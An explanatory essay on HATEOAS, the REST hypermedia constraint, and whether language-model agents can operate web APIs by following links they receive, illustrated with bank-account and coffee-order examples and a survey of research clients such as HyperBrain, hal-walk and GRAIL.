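# HATEOAS and AI agents: can a model use a service whose interface it does not know in advance?

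## What is HATEOAS, and why did few programs use it?

HATEOAS, short for "hypermedia as the engine of application state", is a design rule for services on a network. A program that uses such a service starts with a single address rather than a list of the service's operations, and every response contains links and forms for whatever the program can do next. Roy Fielding, a computer scientist who worked on the standards behind the web, made the rule part of REST, the architectural style he set out in his 2000 doctoral dissertation. People use websites this way. They can buy a book from an online shop by following links and filling in forms, without first studying a list of the shop's addresses. Most ordinary software did not follow the rule, largely because a program has no good way to decide what to do with a link that its programmer did not expect. Language models might be able to make that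 decision, so the idea is being discussed again.

An API (application programming interface) is the interface through which one program uses another's data and functions. On the web, the two programs usually exchange messages over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use. The client sends a request made up of a method such as GET (fetch something) or POST (submit something), an address, and sometimes a body of data. The server returns a response with a status code indicating success or failure, and usually a body of data.

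An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, sees their results and chooses again. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) similarly defines agents as models "calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Nordic APIs' *HATEOAS*, an article on the rule's relevance to AI, lists tool calling as one of the critical components of such systems. The tools are functions, many of them API calls, that ordinary software runs at the model's request. Before it acts, the model usually gets a tool schema for each one, which is a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, purpose and arguments. These schemas form a fixed interface, meaning that somebody has written down the possible operations ahead of time, and HATEOAS is the main alternative to this approach.

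### Fielding's constraint

In *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, the fifth chapter of his dissertation, Fielding (2000) started from an empty design and added constraints one by one until the result matched the web. Under these constraints, clients are separate from servers. Each request carries everything the server needs to understand it, so the server keeps no record of the session. Each response is marked, explicitly or implicitly, as safe or unsafe to store and reuse. Intermediaries such as proxies can sit between client and server, and the server may send code for the client to run.

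Fielding considered the uniform interface the central constraint. It means that all components communicate in the same general way, whatever the service is about. He acknowledged that communicating in a standardized form is less efficient than using one built for a particular application. But the uniform interface lets clients and servers change independently, which matters a lot when different organizations run them.

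The uniform interface has four parts. First, every resource has an identifier, in practice a web address. A resource is anything one can name, including something that changes, such as today's weather in Los Angeles. Second, clients read and change resources by exchanging representations of them, such as an HTML page. Third, messages contain what a recipient needs to interpret them. The fourth part is hypermedia as the engine of application state, which Fielding listed by name but explained only near the end of the chapter.

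"Application" there means a task that somebody carries out, like looking up a word in an online dictionary, and its "state" is roughly the point the user has reached. The client keeps that state and moves forward by "examining and choosing from among the alternative state transitions" in the representations it currently holds. Fielding remarked that this is exactly how a browser works, but he also allowed the client to be a robot collecting pages for an index, a personal agent looking for data that fits certain criteria, or a maintenance program looking for broken links. The style therefore included automated clients from the beginning, but each of them had one narrow job. A program that checks for broken links, for example, can follow every link without knowing what the links are for.

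By 2008, developers were calling almost any interface over HTTP a "REST API," which frustrated Fielding. In *REST APIs must be hypertext-driven* (2008), he criticized an interface named SocialSite, which he classed as RPC, or remote procedure call, because the client calls particular functions on the server and has to know them beforehand. The post gives six rules for using the name REST. The most important here is that a client should enter an API "with no prior knowledge beyond the initial URI" (essentially a web address) and a set of standardized media types (the declared formats of responses). After that, the client must choose each step from options the server has provided.

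In the same post, Fielding writes that an API must not define fixed names or hierarchies for its resources, because clients would then start to build addresses themselves. He wants designers to put nearly all of their descriptive effort into media types and link names, and hardly any into listing which methods to use on which addresses. He says that in most violations, "out-of-band information is driving interaction instead of hypertext". Out-of-band information is anything the client needs that does not come in the server's responses, usually documentation.

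The 2008 rule still requires the client to understand the formats and the HTTP methods. The client relies on prior knowledge of these standards, which many services share, rather than prior knowledge of the individual service.

### A bank account with and without links

The stock illustration is a bank account. Suppose a client fetches an account that holds $100. A response that follows the constraint might look like this:

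```
{
  "balance": 100.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "_links": {
    "self":     { "href": "/accounts/7731" },
    "deposit":  { "href": "/accounts/7731/deposits" },
    "withdraw": { "href": "/accounts/7731/withdrawals" },
    "transfer": { "href": "/accounts/7731/transfers" },
    "close":    { "href": "/accounts/7731/closure" }
  }
}
```

Later the owner overdraws the account, and the client fetches it again:

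```
{
  "balance": -25.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "_links": {
    "self":    { "href": "/accounts/7731" },
    "deposit": { "href": "/accounts/7731/deposits" }
  }
}
```

Only the deposit link remains, apart from the link back to the account itself. The server applied the bank's overdraft policy and sent the result, so the client did not need a copy of the policy. Each of the four actions in the first response is an affordance, an action that the response presents as available. Each link is a hypermedia control, a term that Gross and Revelle (2024) use in *Preserving REST-ful Visibility Of Rich Web Applications With Generalized Hypermedia Controls* for elements in a document that encode or imply a request to a remote system. Links and forms are familiar examples.

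Carson Gross, a lecturer at Montana State University who writes web libraries, contrasted an HTML page for a bank account with the plain data response a fixed interface might return, which holds only the account number, the balance and a status of "good". The data response is shorter and easy for a program to parse. But the programmer has to learn from documentation what "good" means, which operations exist, what their addresses are, and which of them an overdrawn account still permits, then write all of that into the client's code. If the bank later lets overdrawn customers ask for a credit extension, the HTML page includes a new link on the next request, while the programmer has to release a new version of the fixed client.

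Gross concluded that a truly RESTful API needs no version numbers or even documentation. That holds for a web page read by a person, but for a program it goes further than Fielding did, since he expected designers to document their media types with some care. In the HTML example, the browser can display the new page without any code specific to overdrafts, but this works only because the person reading the page knows what an overdraft is.

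### Link relations and media types

The words "deposit" and "close" in the example are link relations, labels that say what a link is for. The client finds a link by its label and uses the address that comes with it, so the bank can change its addresses without breaking the client. Fowler (2010), in *Richardson Maturity Model*, gives a longer example in which a patient books a doctor's appointment. The hospital's server returns the open slots, each with a link to book it. After the patient books one, the server returns links for cancelling, adding a test, changing the time, updating contact details and getting help. Widely used relations such as "self" are written as plain words and listed in a public registry. A relation that a server defines for its own use has a full address as its name, to avoid clashes.

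Link relations don't fully specify how to use a link. In Fowler's example, the "self" and "cancel" links point to the same address, and a developer has to work out that the first calls for GET and the second for DELETE. Fowler was fairly relaxed about this, presenting links as hints to help developers find the right page of the documentation.

The media type is meant to close such gaps. In comments under the 2008 post, Fielding (2008) explained that the format specifies either the method or how the client can determine it. In HTML, an ordinary link implies GET, and a form has an attribute that names its method. Plain JSON, the data format that most APIs use, has no standard way to mark a string as a link or to specify a method for it.

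Several formats add the missing conventions on top of JSON. HAL (Hypertext Application Language), first proposed in 2012, reserves a place for links, and the two account responses above use it. HAL covers links and stops there, so a client that finds "deposit" has the address but must learn elsewhere that a deposit takes a POST request with an amount. Siren has links as well, and adds actions that work much like HTML forms:

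```
"actions": [
  {
    "name": "deposit",
    "title": "Pay money into this account",
    "method": "POST",
    "href": "/accounts/7731/deposits",
    "type": "application/json",
    "fields": [ { "name": "amount", "type": "number" } ]
  }
]
```

Here the response includes the method, the address and the expected input, so a client that knows Siren can construct a valid request for an action it has not encountered before, such as a deposit. The client still needs a way to decide whether to make one.

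### Why most APIs stopped short

The usual yardstick for all this is the Richardson maturity model. Leonard Richardson, a programmer and co-author of books on REST, had gone through about a hundred API designs and noticed that they fell into groups according to which web technologies they used. He presented the grouping in a talk in 2008, and Fowler's article made it famous. With Fowler's appointment example, the levels look like this:

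| Level | What the API adds | Booking the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | HTTP serves only as transport, with one address for everything | The client posts its search for slots and its booking to the same address |
| 1 | Each resource has its own address | The client posts the booking to the address of a particular slot |
| 2 | HTTP methods and status codes keep their standard meanings | The client searches with GET and books with POST; code 409 means that somebody else got the slot first |
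| 3 | Responses contain hypermedia controls | Each slot comes with a link for booking it, and the appointment comes with links for what can follow |

Level 3 is HATEOAS. Fowler stressed that Fielding considers level 3 a precondition for REST, so in Fielding's view an API at level 2 is not REST. Ralphson reports in *Why there is no such thing as the Richardson Maturity Model* that Richardson called his model "very embarrassing" in 2015 and said that a designer needs a technical or political reason to move up its levels.

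Few web services used HATEOAS. *Which RESTful API Design Rules Are Important* (2021) reports that four of 20 web services complied with it in one earlier analysis, and that eight of 12 APIs put no links in their responses in another. *RESTful or RESTless* (2019) surveyed top web APIs and found that HTTP methods were widely used while resource linking was "hardly ever applied". *Do RESTful API Design Rules Have an Impact on the Understandability* (2023) cites work showing that many APIs claimed to be RESTful but few were. The first two samples are very small, but nothing in this literature suggests that HATEOAS was common.

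In *An interview with Leonard Richardson*, published by the project behind Gross's web library htmx, Richardson gave mostly commercial reasons why services stopped at level 2. He said everybody now understands addresses, and anyone who cares about performance has to understand HTTP, which is enough for level 2. The benefit of level 3 is interoperability, which lets customers combine a service with other systems in ways its owner did not foresee. A company that runs the only server, and often writes the official clients too, may not want that. Richardson's examples were Netflix, which offered a hypermedia API until its streaming business was big enough to dictate terms, and Twitter, which cut off clients that became too popular and later banned all third-party clients.

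The places where Richardson saw hypermedia succeed fit this account. Canonical, a company heavily involved in open-source software, wanted many outside tools to work with its API but had too few developers to maintain clients for them. In the American public library system, many independent institutions run their own servers, and it was easy to persuade them to use a hypermedia protocol for ebooks. But Richardson also gave an example that counts against hypermedia. Libraries still record loans with a protocol from 1993 that uses no web technology. He considers it bad, but it survives because equipment from different vendors can use it. Agreement within a field can therefore make systems interoperable without any links, and adding links may not help much if that agreement is missing.

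The move from XML to JSON made HATEOAS harder to adopt. Early web APIs used XML, which can include link and form elements from other standards. Developers then moved to JSON, which has no such elements and no built-in way to import them. According to Richardson, by 2011 all new web APIs used a format without hypermedia controls, and anyone who wanted controls had to define a new media type first. Gross gives a similar history and also explains how APIs without hypermedia came to be called REST. REST had been the alternative to SOAP, a cumbersome XML protocol for remote procedure calls, so people called JSON APIs REST because they were not SOAP. Some did add links, but nearly all of those still needed published documentation, which suggests that the links did not guide clients as Fielding intended.

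Some API producers were also simply reluctant. The industry blog API Evangelist (2025) describes years of trying to persuade them to adopt HAL, Siren and similar formats. Producers replied that they had no time to learn the formats or that mobile networks allowed only the bare minimum. Some of this reluctance was surely short-sighted, but some came from developers who had thought about the idea and preferred documentation.

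A programmer writing under the name autarch (2008) answered Fielding's post a day after it appeared, in *But I Like Docs, Roy!*. The example was a small Netflix client that searches for a film, shows the results to a person and adds the chosen film to a queue. If the client's developer didn't know the addresses in advance, the client would have to start at the root, find something labelled as search, work out what to send, and perhaps make ten requests before it learned where to submit anything. A developer who needs one small part of a service wants a page that gives the address for that part. If each step takes human intelligence, autarch argued, one might as well use a browser, since the whole purpose of an API is to automate things without a person present.

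A commenter named Aristotle replied that such clients already existed. AtomPub, a protocol for publishing to weblogs, works through links, and many desktop programs used it. The client scans a response for a link with a known relation, such as "search", and follows it. The service has to document the response format, and clients for different services can then share most of their code. Autarch answered that this is great for AtomPub but doesn't help a service with its own one-off formats.

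Both were partly right, as AtomPub shows. Links let the people who wrote those weblog programs avoid hard-coding addresses, but they still had to know in advance what an entry was and why somebody would want to publish one. When a service is unlike any other, understanding its subject is most of the work of writing a program for it.

### Who decides which link to follow?

Gross turned this into a general argument against hypermedia for machines in *HATEOAS is for Humans* (2016), an essay on the site of intercooler.js, an earlier library of his. The essay starts with a web page that shows a contact's name and email address, with links to edit, email or archive the contact. The browser displays the page without any knowledge of contacts, and a person picks a link. On this view, HATEOAS is simple, and anyone who has built a traditional website has already implemented it.

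Gross then considers a bank account in XML with links to deposit, withdraw, transfer and close. It satisfies the constraint as well as the contact page does, but its recipient is probably a script. The actions can change from one response to the next, and the script usually can't adapt to them. Its programmer could try to handle every action that might appear or have the script hand unfamiliar ones to a person, but both are hard. In practice the script will handle a few actions and ignore the others, so the effort of sending those is wasted.

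Gross says the script lacks agency because, unlike a person, it cannot reasonably decide what to do when a new and unexpected action appears. He half-jokingly describes human users as a service to the server, which has all the data and available actions but no purpose of its own. He concludes that hypermedia is worthwhile only when something with agency uses it, and that machines can make do with level 2 APIs or remote procedure calls, though he admits he is unsure of the right answer for machines. He also writes that code does not "(yet)" have agency, and adds, "Once we have strong AI, maybe the situation changes."

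"Wasted" is somewhat too strong even for the software of 2016. A script written to recognize only the "withdraw" relation can still check whether the link is there before it tries a withdrawal, and it keeps working when the address changes. *Explaining REST and Hypertext* (2008) describes a more ambitious program, a robot named Spam-E that finds and deletes spam on wikis. Its programmers don't need to know any site's addresses, and no site has to publish a description of its service. They give the robot logic for a few defined media types and the basic meaning of the HTTP methods. But they also chose its one goal and the actions that serve it. Gross's argument is about actions that no programmer anticipated, so neither AtomPub nor Spam-E is a counterexample to it.

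Ruben Verborgh, a researcher on web interfaces for machines, had come close to the opposite conclusion a year earlier. *Fostering intelligence by enabling it* (Verborgh, 2015) argued that machines need hypermedia controls more than people do, because they cope worse with unfamiliar surroundings. A person on a page without links can at least try editing the address by hand, but a program facing an API without controls is not shown which actions are available. Verborgh wanted services to consist of reusable, self-describing parts, so that a clever client could break a task into steps and find the parts it needed.

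Gross saw little point in sending controls to clients that could not use them, and Verborgh thought that clients able to use them would never appear while services withheld the controls. Both can be right, in which case neither service developers nor client developers have a reason to go first. Verborgh conceded that in 2015 there were no agents that could use the controls, nor any sign of such agents.

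Richardson's talk *LCODC$SSU and the coming automated web* (2013) is the most specific about what was missing. He delivered it in the character of a technology executive in the year 2000, who predicts that by 2007 the client computer will choose which link to follow, with no person involved in each request. The large obstacle the executive sees is that a program can process the tags in a web page, but the information needed for an informed choice is in the prose between the tags, and computers are terrible at prose. The remedy would be to spell out in a formal vocabulary everything a human reader picks up from the text, which is so much work that it would keep people away. The tempting shortcut is to drop hypermedia, document the whole site in advance, and have programmers build clients from the documentation. Such clients are easy to get started with but hard to change later. The industry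 had taken this shortcut by the time Richardson gave the talk.

Fielding had also relied on prose. He wrote in the 2008 comments that when a client submits something with POST, the surrounding page should show "you or your agent" what to expect, through standard relations and human-readable text. A script could not use the text. In the same comments he anticipated Gross's objection, writing that the client, whether a user or an agent, "has to decide what transition to take, not what interface to use". Hypermedia was meant to supply the interface and leave that decision to the client.

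Language models can read the prose, which removes the obstacle in Richardson's talk. It is less clear whether they also meet Gross's objection, because reading an option and judging it are different abilities. The API designer Mike Amundsen points out in *Going Beyond the Hyperlink* that a link establishes only that a step is possible, not that it is sensible, safe or likely to succeed. People make up for this by skimming, trying something tentatively and backing out when it looks wrong. An automated client that gives every link equal weight resorts to trial and error, which can do serious harm if one of the links closes a bank account. Can a language model make the decisions that earlier clients could not, about actions that neither its developers nor its user knew about when the task began?

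## How does a language model act through links it has just received?

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to send its requests and bring back the responses. That software is the harness, the ordinary program around the model that also holds credentials, such as the user's login, and enforces limits. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the user's goal in plain words, the address of the service's entry point, and a tool schema for one general tool:

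```
http_request(method, url, body)
```

The tool contains nothing specific to any service, so it works equally well for a bank, a library or a coffee shop. The model has to get all information about the service from the responses.

### The loop

The agent then works through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call. The first one is normally a GET request to the entry point.
2. The harness checks the call against its limits, adds the credentials and sends the request.
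3. The harness adds the server's response to the model's context, which is the text the model can see when it writes its next output.
4. The model reads the response, picks a control that serves the goal, copies its method and address, and fills in its fields. This is the next tool call, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of requests.

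In this loop, the language model takes the place of the person at a browser. *Signifiers as a First-class Abstraction in Hypermedia Multi-Agent Systems* (Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) compares earlier automated clients, whose choices were pre-programmed, to an agent that reflexively picks up any item near it.

Each new response is supposed to replace the previous set of choices, but the old responses usually stay in the model's context. The model can therefore reuse a link that no longer applies, or notice that its order has the address `/orders/58` and try `/orders/57`. It is then guessing at the interface, which Fielding's rule was meant to make unnecessary. The general tool above doesn't prevent this. A stricter harness could accept only addresses from the latest response, or let the model choose a link by name and then look up the address for it. It could also refuse to send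 credentials to any server other than the service's own, which helps if a response contains a harmful link.

In principle, the controls can be in any format the model can read. DabApps' *Could AI Bring About a Hypermedia Renaissance?* argues that agents don't need carefully designed JSON, only clear information about which actions exist and how to invoke them, and that plain text could do. So the search for the right media type may matter less than it used to. But a harness that enforces the rules above still needs controls it can parse, because ordinary software can't check a request against a paragraph of prose.

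### Ordering a coffee

*Spring Restbucks* is a sample web service based on the coffee shop in *REST in Practice*, a book by Jim Webber, Savas Parastatidis and Ian Robinson. The shop below is a made-up, much simpler version. Its responses use Siren, the format whose actions include a method and fields, and omit some details that a real service would need.

A user asks the agent for a small latte costing at most $5, and for the receipt. The user has already saved a card with the shop. The model begins at the entry point:

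```
GET /

200 OK
{
  "properties": { "small latte": 4.20, "large latte": 4.90 },
  "actions": [
    { "name": "order", "method": "POST", "href": "/orders",
      "fields": [ { "name": "drink", "type": "text" } ] }
  ],
  "links": [ { "rel": ["past-orders"], "href": "/orders" } ]
}
```

The price is within the limit and the user's past orders are irrelevant, so the model picks "order" and fills in the one field:

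```
POST /orders
{ "drink": "small latte" }

201 Created
{
  "properties": { "order": 58, "status": "unpaid", "total": 4.20 },
  "actions": [
    { "name": "pay", "method": "POST", "href": "/orders/58/payment",
      "fields": [ { "name": "amount", "type": "number" } ] },
    { "name": "cancel", "method": "DELETE", "href": "/orders/58" }
  ]
}
```

The model now has two new actions, and neither was in the first response. It tries to pay, and the request fails:

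```
POST /orders/58/payment
{ "amount": 4.20 }

409 Conflict
{
  "properties": {
    "error": "No payment taken. The shop is now busy. Choose a
              pickup time, 10:40 or later, and then pay."
  },
  "actions": [
    { "name": "choose-pickup", "method": "PUT",
      "href": "/orders/58/pickup",
      "fields": [ { "name": "time", "type": "time" } ] },
    { "name": "cancel", "method": "DELETE", "href": "/orders/58" }
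  ]
}
```

The "pay" action was valid when the server sent it, but other customers arrived in the meantime. A control reflects the state of the service when the server wrote the response, and that state can change before the client acts. The error response names the missing step and includes the control for taking it, so the model can continue without looking anything up.

It does have to make a decision, however. The user said nothing about pickup times, and whoever wrote the harness had probably never thought about them. This is the situation in which Gross expected a script to get stuck. The model could reasonably take the earliest slot, or ask the user first if the wait were two hours. Suppose it sends 10:40. The server returns the unpaid order with "pay" and "cancel" again, and this time the payment works:

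```
POST /orders/58/payment
{ "amount": 4.20 }

200 OK
{
  "properties": { "order": 58, "status": "paid", "pickup": "10:40" },
  "links": [ { "rel": ["receipt"], "href": "/orders/58/receipt" } ]
}
```

The response now includes "receipt" and no longer includes "cancel". The model fetches the receipt and gives it to the user with the pickup time. If the user then wants to cancel, the model should report that the shop no longer offers this, even though the old "cancel" action is still in its context.

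The failure in this example is easy to handle because the server made it clear that it had taken no money. A dropped connection is harder, since the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) notes that agents retry often, and lists repeating a write (a request that changes something) among the avoidable failures. Here that could mean paying twice. Before retrying, the agent can fetch the order again, through a "self" link that the samples omit, and see which controls it gets. If "receipt" is there and "pay" is not, the payment succeeded. If "pay" is still there, the payment probably failed, but it could still be in progress, so a careful shop would also make sure that a repeated payment request has no further effect.

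### A set of choices that depends on the state

A little notation makes the difference from a fixed interface easier to see. Let T be the set of tools that the model knows at the start of a task. With a fixed interface, the model's action at step k comes from the same set every time:

$$a_k \in T$$

With hypermedia, the action comes from A(s, u), the set of controls that the server offers to user u when the service is in state s:

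$$a_k \in A(s_k, u)$$

The action may change the state to $s_{k+1}$, and the server then works out the set again. For order 58, the sets are roughly these:

```
A(unpaid, customer)            = { pay, cancel }
A(unpaid and busy, customer)   = { choose-pickup, cancel }
A(paid, customer)              = { receipt }
A(paid, barista)               = { mark-ready, refund }
```

A fixed interface for the same shop would have all of these actions in T from the beginning, except perhaps the barista's. After paying, the model would still see "cancel" among its tools and would have to find out from documentation or an error that cancelling no longer works. However, it would also see the receipt action from the start, while the hypermedia client sees it only after paying. Unlike a T written beforehand, A(s, u) can also contain an action that the shop introduced after the task began.

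The hypermedia agent also has a fixed T, with `http_request` as its only member, so the model's important choice is which arguments to pass, not which tool to call. The two designs are also close because a tool schema is effectively a hypermedia affordance already, according to Darrel Miller, an API architect at Microsoft, in the Nordic APIs article. He says tool schemas still lack a way to use the application's state to determine which tools are currently relevant. A harness could do this by filtering T before every step, but it would then need its own copy of the shop's rules about when an order can be cancelled. In the hypermedia version, those rules stay on the server.

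The model sees which links A(s, u) contains, but not why. Affordant's *Wire contract*, part of the documentation for a software library that works this way, gives three reasons for a missing link: the caller is not authorized, the state is wrong (the order has already shipped, say), or the feature is switched off. The client only checks whether the link is present. This is fine for a program that shows or hides a button, but I think it is less satisfactory for an agent whose user has asked it to cancel an order, because the useful reply depends on the reason. If the drink is already made, there is nothing to do, but if the harness has logged in with the wrong account, the user can fix that. Unlike a script, a model could use a short explanation included in the service's response.

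The "u" can cover more than permissions. Vachtsevanou and colleagues borrow a definition from psychology in which an affordance is a relation between an agent's ability and a situation, and an agent can use it only when both are present. In their example, an agent can close a robotic arm's gripper if the gripper is open and the agent can log in as an operator. Their prototype has two agents that reason in different ways, and each perceives only the action descriptions that suit its abilities. These conditions are only recommendations and do not prevent an agent from trying other actions. A(s, u) is therefore the set of actions that the server shows, which can differ from the set it would accept.

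### Clients that people have built

An agent doesn't need a language model to turn a link or form it has just received into a request. In *Do you want to play a game?*, Beaumont and Collier (2024) built agents that play tic-tac-toe through a hypermedia API. An agent knows one entry point, registers for a game there, and receives links to the board and a form for each possible move. It reads the address, method and required input for a move from the form, so the move addresses aren't hard-coded.

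The agents don't know at first which moves are good. They learn this by reinforcement learning, playing many complete games with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss. In one setup, a new agent could also ask a more experienced one for advice. Averaged over several runs, the advised agent earned more reward than an agent learning alone and needed fewer games to reach a set level. This comparison tests advice between learners, so it provides little evidence about whether links work better than a fixed interface. The approach is also hard to transfer to ordinary services, where trial and error can do harm. Beaumont and Collier also assume that responses contain only valid actions, which the busy coffee shop briefly failed to guarantee.

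A language model uses general knowledge to choose among links instead of learning by trial and error on each service. HyperBrain, from the University of St. Gallen, was an early client of this kind (Vachtsevanou, Lemée and colleagues, 2023). It accepts a goal in natural language and uses a language model to decide which of the available controls to use in the current context. In a demonstration on Wikipedia, it worked towards a high-level goal by selecting and following links, with only the pages' markup to guide it.

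Vachtsevanou and colleagues call this kind of navigation effective in a five-page conference paper built around a demonstration scenario. I read this as showing that the loop can work, not as an estimate of how often it does. Wikipedia is also an easy place to try it. The demonstration used simple hyperlinks, so the client had no fields to fill in. Links there are usually labelled with the name of their subject, which a language model has very likely read about in training. Following a wrong link changes nothing, and the client can go back. The links on an article are also nearly the same for every reader and don't depend on what the reader did before, so the demonstration barely tests the dependence on s and u that makes the coffee order interesting. *LLM-WikiRace* (2026) has since turned Wikipedia navigation into a benchmark with three levels of difficulty, which allows success rates to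 be compared.

Some of the same researchers later considered a smaller role for the model. In *A Vision for LLM-based Interaction Assistance for Autonomous Agents*, Vachtsevanou, Lemée and colleagues imagine an office building where a conventional software agent has to provide more light for somebody who is reading. The agent may look for an action called "on" when the lamp's description calls it "activate", or have a brightness in lux when the lamp expects a percentage. It may also miss that opening the blinds would work equally well in daytime. A person would solve these problems with common sense, but a conventional agent fails. The researchers propose that the agent send a language model narrow questions, such as whether two labels refer to the same concept, and handle the rest itself. This would presumably be easier to check than a model that makes every choice, but the paper, presented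 at a workshop in 2025, does not test how well the idea works.

Two other projects let a model change data on the server. openknowledge's *HATEOAS Agent*, a small project by Tim Wüllner and Arne Limburg, connects a model to Spring Restbucks using OpenAI's library for building agents. Its prompt contains a single entry point. The suggested tasks include counting the orders, adding up what customers owe, creating a drink for 50 cents, raising its price to 2 euros and deleting it. These tasks test the idea better than browsing Wikipedia does, because the model has to construct valid requests and its mistakes can alter stored data. Restbucks primarily uses HAL, whose links don't specify a method, so the model needs some other way to know that deleting a drink takes a DELETE request. The project includes instructions for running these tasks but no results.

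The stakes are higher in MoneyMate, an agent that transfers money. Spring I/O's *REST is for agents* (2026), the announcement of a conference talk, presents the agent as "guided entirely by the API" instead of by hard-coded tools. MoneyMate is also a demonstration, and one successful transfer on stage would be very little evidence of how often it makes wrong ones.

All of these clients call the model at each decision, even if they have done the same task a hundred times. Mike Kelly, who wrote the HAL specification, *JSON Hypertext Application Language* (2023), built hal-walk to try to avoid this. According to the tool's documentation on Pkg Stats' *hal-walk* page, an agent first explores an unfamiliar API by following links while the tool records every step. The tool then exports the successful path as a list of steps that a simple program can run without a model.

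During exploration, the model mostly uses three commands. "Start" fetches the entry point, "describe" fetches the documentation for a link relation, and "follow" uses the link. The API serves the documentation as a text page with the method, the expected input and an example, which HAL links leave out. "Follow" takes the name of a relation instead of an address, which makes it harder for the model to request anything the API hasn't linked to. SkillsMP's *working-with-hal-apis*, a set of instructions for a model using the tool, also forbids constructing addresses and requires the model to read about an unfamiliar relation before acting on it.

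The tool checks the body of a request against a schema before sending the request, but the model supplies that schema by copying it from the documentation. If the model leaves the schema out, the tool infers one from the body itself, so the check is unlikely to catch a mistake in the body.

For a HAL version of the coffee shop on a quiet day, the exported path would look something like this:

```
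{
  "steps": [
    { "id": "step1", "action": "start", "url": "/" },
    { "id": "step2", "action": "follow", "from": "step1",
      "relation": "order", "method": "POST",
      "input": { "body": { "drink": "small latte" } } },
    { "id": "step3", "action": "follow", "from": "step2",
      "relation": "pay", "method": "POST",
      "input": { "body": { "amount": 4.20 } } }
  ]
}
```

The path refers to links by relation, so it should keep working if the shop changes its addresses. It should also be cheaper and more predictable than calling a model each time, though Pkg Stats has no measurements of either. However, the saved path is an ordinary script again. If the payment fails with the 409 response on a busy day, the program running the path has no way to decide on a pickup time. It might be sensible to run the saved path by default and call the model only when the expected link is missing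 or a request fails.

The exported path can also omit a step that the service requires. An agent can jump back to an earlier position in its recording, and the tool then shows the stored response without contacting the server. The export takes the shortest route between two recorded positions. Suppose the agent creates an order, chooses a pickup time, jumps back to the stored order and pays from there. The shortest route goes straight from ordering to paying and omits choosing the pickup time, which made the payment possible. Jumping back also restores old controls, such as a "cancel" that the shop has since withdrawn. If earlier actions affect later ones in a service, someone should test an exported path before relying on it.

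Mike Amundsen's GRAIL (Goal-Resolution through Affordance-Informed Logic) is more about recovering from failure. Nordic APIs quotes Amundsen as saying that it lets agents with no prior knowledge of the service "try things, fail gracefully, learn what's needed, and then continue on". The failed payment in the coffee order follows this pattern. Amundsen has long worked on such clients, and Amundsen's AMEE project grew out of a 2010 program that navigates mazes using a hypermedia format made for them. A maze has so few kinds of move that they can all be programmed in advance, whereas GRAIL is meant for a client that has to discover what it needs as it goes.

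Amundsen explains in an essay on hyperlinks why this takes more than bare links. Amundsen regards a form as a contract that covers the required inputs, the current constraints and what success or failure will probably look like, so a client has a basis for deciding before it acts. That seems right to me, and it suggests a limit on learning from failure. Trying to pay too early does the coffee customer no harm, but some actions do damage when they succeed, and the client then gets no error response to learn from. Amundsen describes GRAIL as an experiment, and the public account of it is a demonstration without success rates.

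None of these demonstrations compares a model using links with the same model using a fixed list of tools on the same service. This may be partly because the usual test environments aren't built for such a comparison. Charpenay reviewed agent frameworks and benchmark datasets for the web in *Intelligent Agents* (2025) and found that all of them are designed for agents that interact through text and images alone, which hides the web's main abstractions from the agent.

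## What must the model still know beforehand?

Fielding's rule lets a client start with one address and an understanding of standard media types. The model that ordered the latte relied on much more. It knew what "pay" means and that paying takes money from somebody's card. It had a budget from the user, and the harness had the user's login. The phrase "no prior knowledge" covers the shop's addresses and the sequence of its steps, but a client needs at least six other things:

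| What the client needs | In the coffee order | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and media type | How HTTP methods work, and where Siren puts its actions | The model's training; the harness needs it too if it checks requests |
| Meaning of a link relation | "pay" settles the bill, and "receipt" leads to a record of it | Training, for everyday words; otherwise a registry or documentation |
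| Accepted values | The shop recognizes "small latte" as a drink | The response, if the form lists the values; otherwise the model guesses |
| Effect of an action | Paying charges the saved card and ends the chance to cancel | Sometimes the response; mostly expectations from training |
| Goal | A small latte for at most $5, and the receipt | The user |
| Credentials | The login for the user's account | The harness, with the user's permission |

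Fielding allowed for prior knowledge of the protocol, the media types and standard link relations. The goal and the credentials have to come from the user's side. Accepted values and the effects of actions are harder to provide, because they differ from service to service and are easy to leave out of a response. Even the coffee shop's order form did not list the accepted values for its "drink" field. The field had the type "text", which permits "latte, small" or "flat white" as readily as "small latte". The model copied the wording of the price list without confirmation that the shop would accept it.

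### Writing the knowledge down for a reasoner

Before language models, researchers tried to give clients this knowledge in formal logic. Verborgh, Arndt and colleagues (2015), in *The Pragmatic Proof*, considered a client that wants a small version of a photograph from an image service. The client can follow any link it finds, but the links don't tell it which ones lead to the goal. Their solution uses RESTdesc, a format in which each description is a rule with a precondition, an HTTP request and a postcondition. In plain words, the rule for a thumbnail is:

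```
IF    an image has a "smallThumbnail" link to T
THEN  the client can send GET T,
      and T is a thumbnail of that image, 80 pixels high
```

Another rule is that a client with an image can POST it to `/images/`, and the image will then have a link to its comments and a "smallThumbnail" link.

A reasoner, which is a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, combines such descriptions into a plan. It receives the facts that the client already has (H), the descriptions (R), background knowledge such as which terms are equivalent (B), and the goal (g). It then looks for a proof that the first three imply some instance g′ of the goal:

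$$H \cup R \cup B \models g'$$

Each use of a description in the proof stands for a request, so the proof is also a plan. The client carries it out as follows:

1. The reasoner produces a proof on the assumption that every request will work as described. For the thumbnail, the proof contains two requests, an upload and a GET, and the address for the GET is still a placeholder.
2. The client sends a request whose details are complete, in this case the upload.
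3. The client adds the server's response, including the thumbnail's real address, to its facts, and the reasoner looks for a new proof.
4. If the new proof needs fewer requests than the old one, the client continues with it. Otherwise it discards the description it has just used and plans again.

The client succeeds when a proof needs no further requests and fails when the reasoner can't find a proof. Verborgh and his co-authors compare this to driving with a map, which helps the driver choose a route, though the driver still steers by the actual road. The server can therefore change the addresses of its thumbnails, but not its upload address, because the upload rule contains `/images/`.

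Planning was fast enough for real tasks, which rarely need more than a few requests. The better of two reasoners planned a chain of 512 requests in about 0.6 seconds and one of 1,024 in 1.5 seconds, or ten seconds when each step had three dependencies. But the benchmark used artificial descriptions generated to fit together, so it could not test whether descriptions of real services would be accurate or complete.

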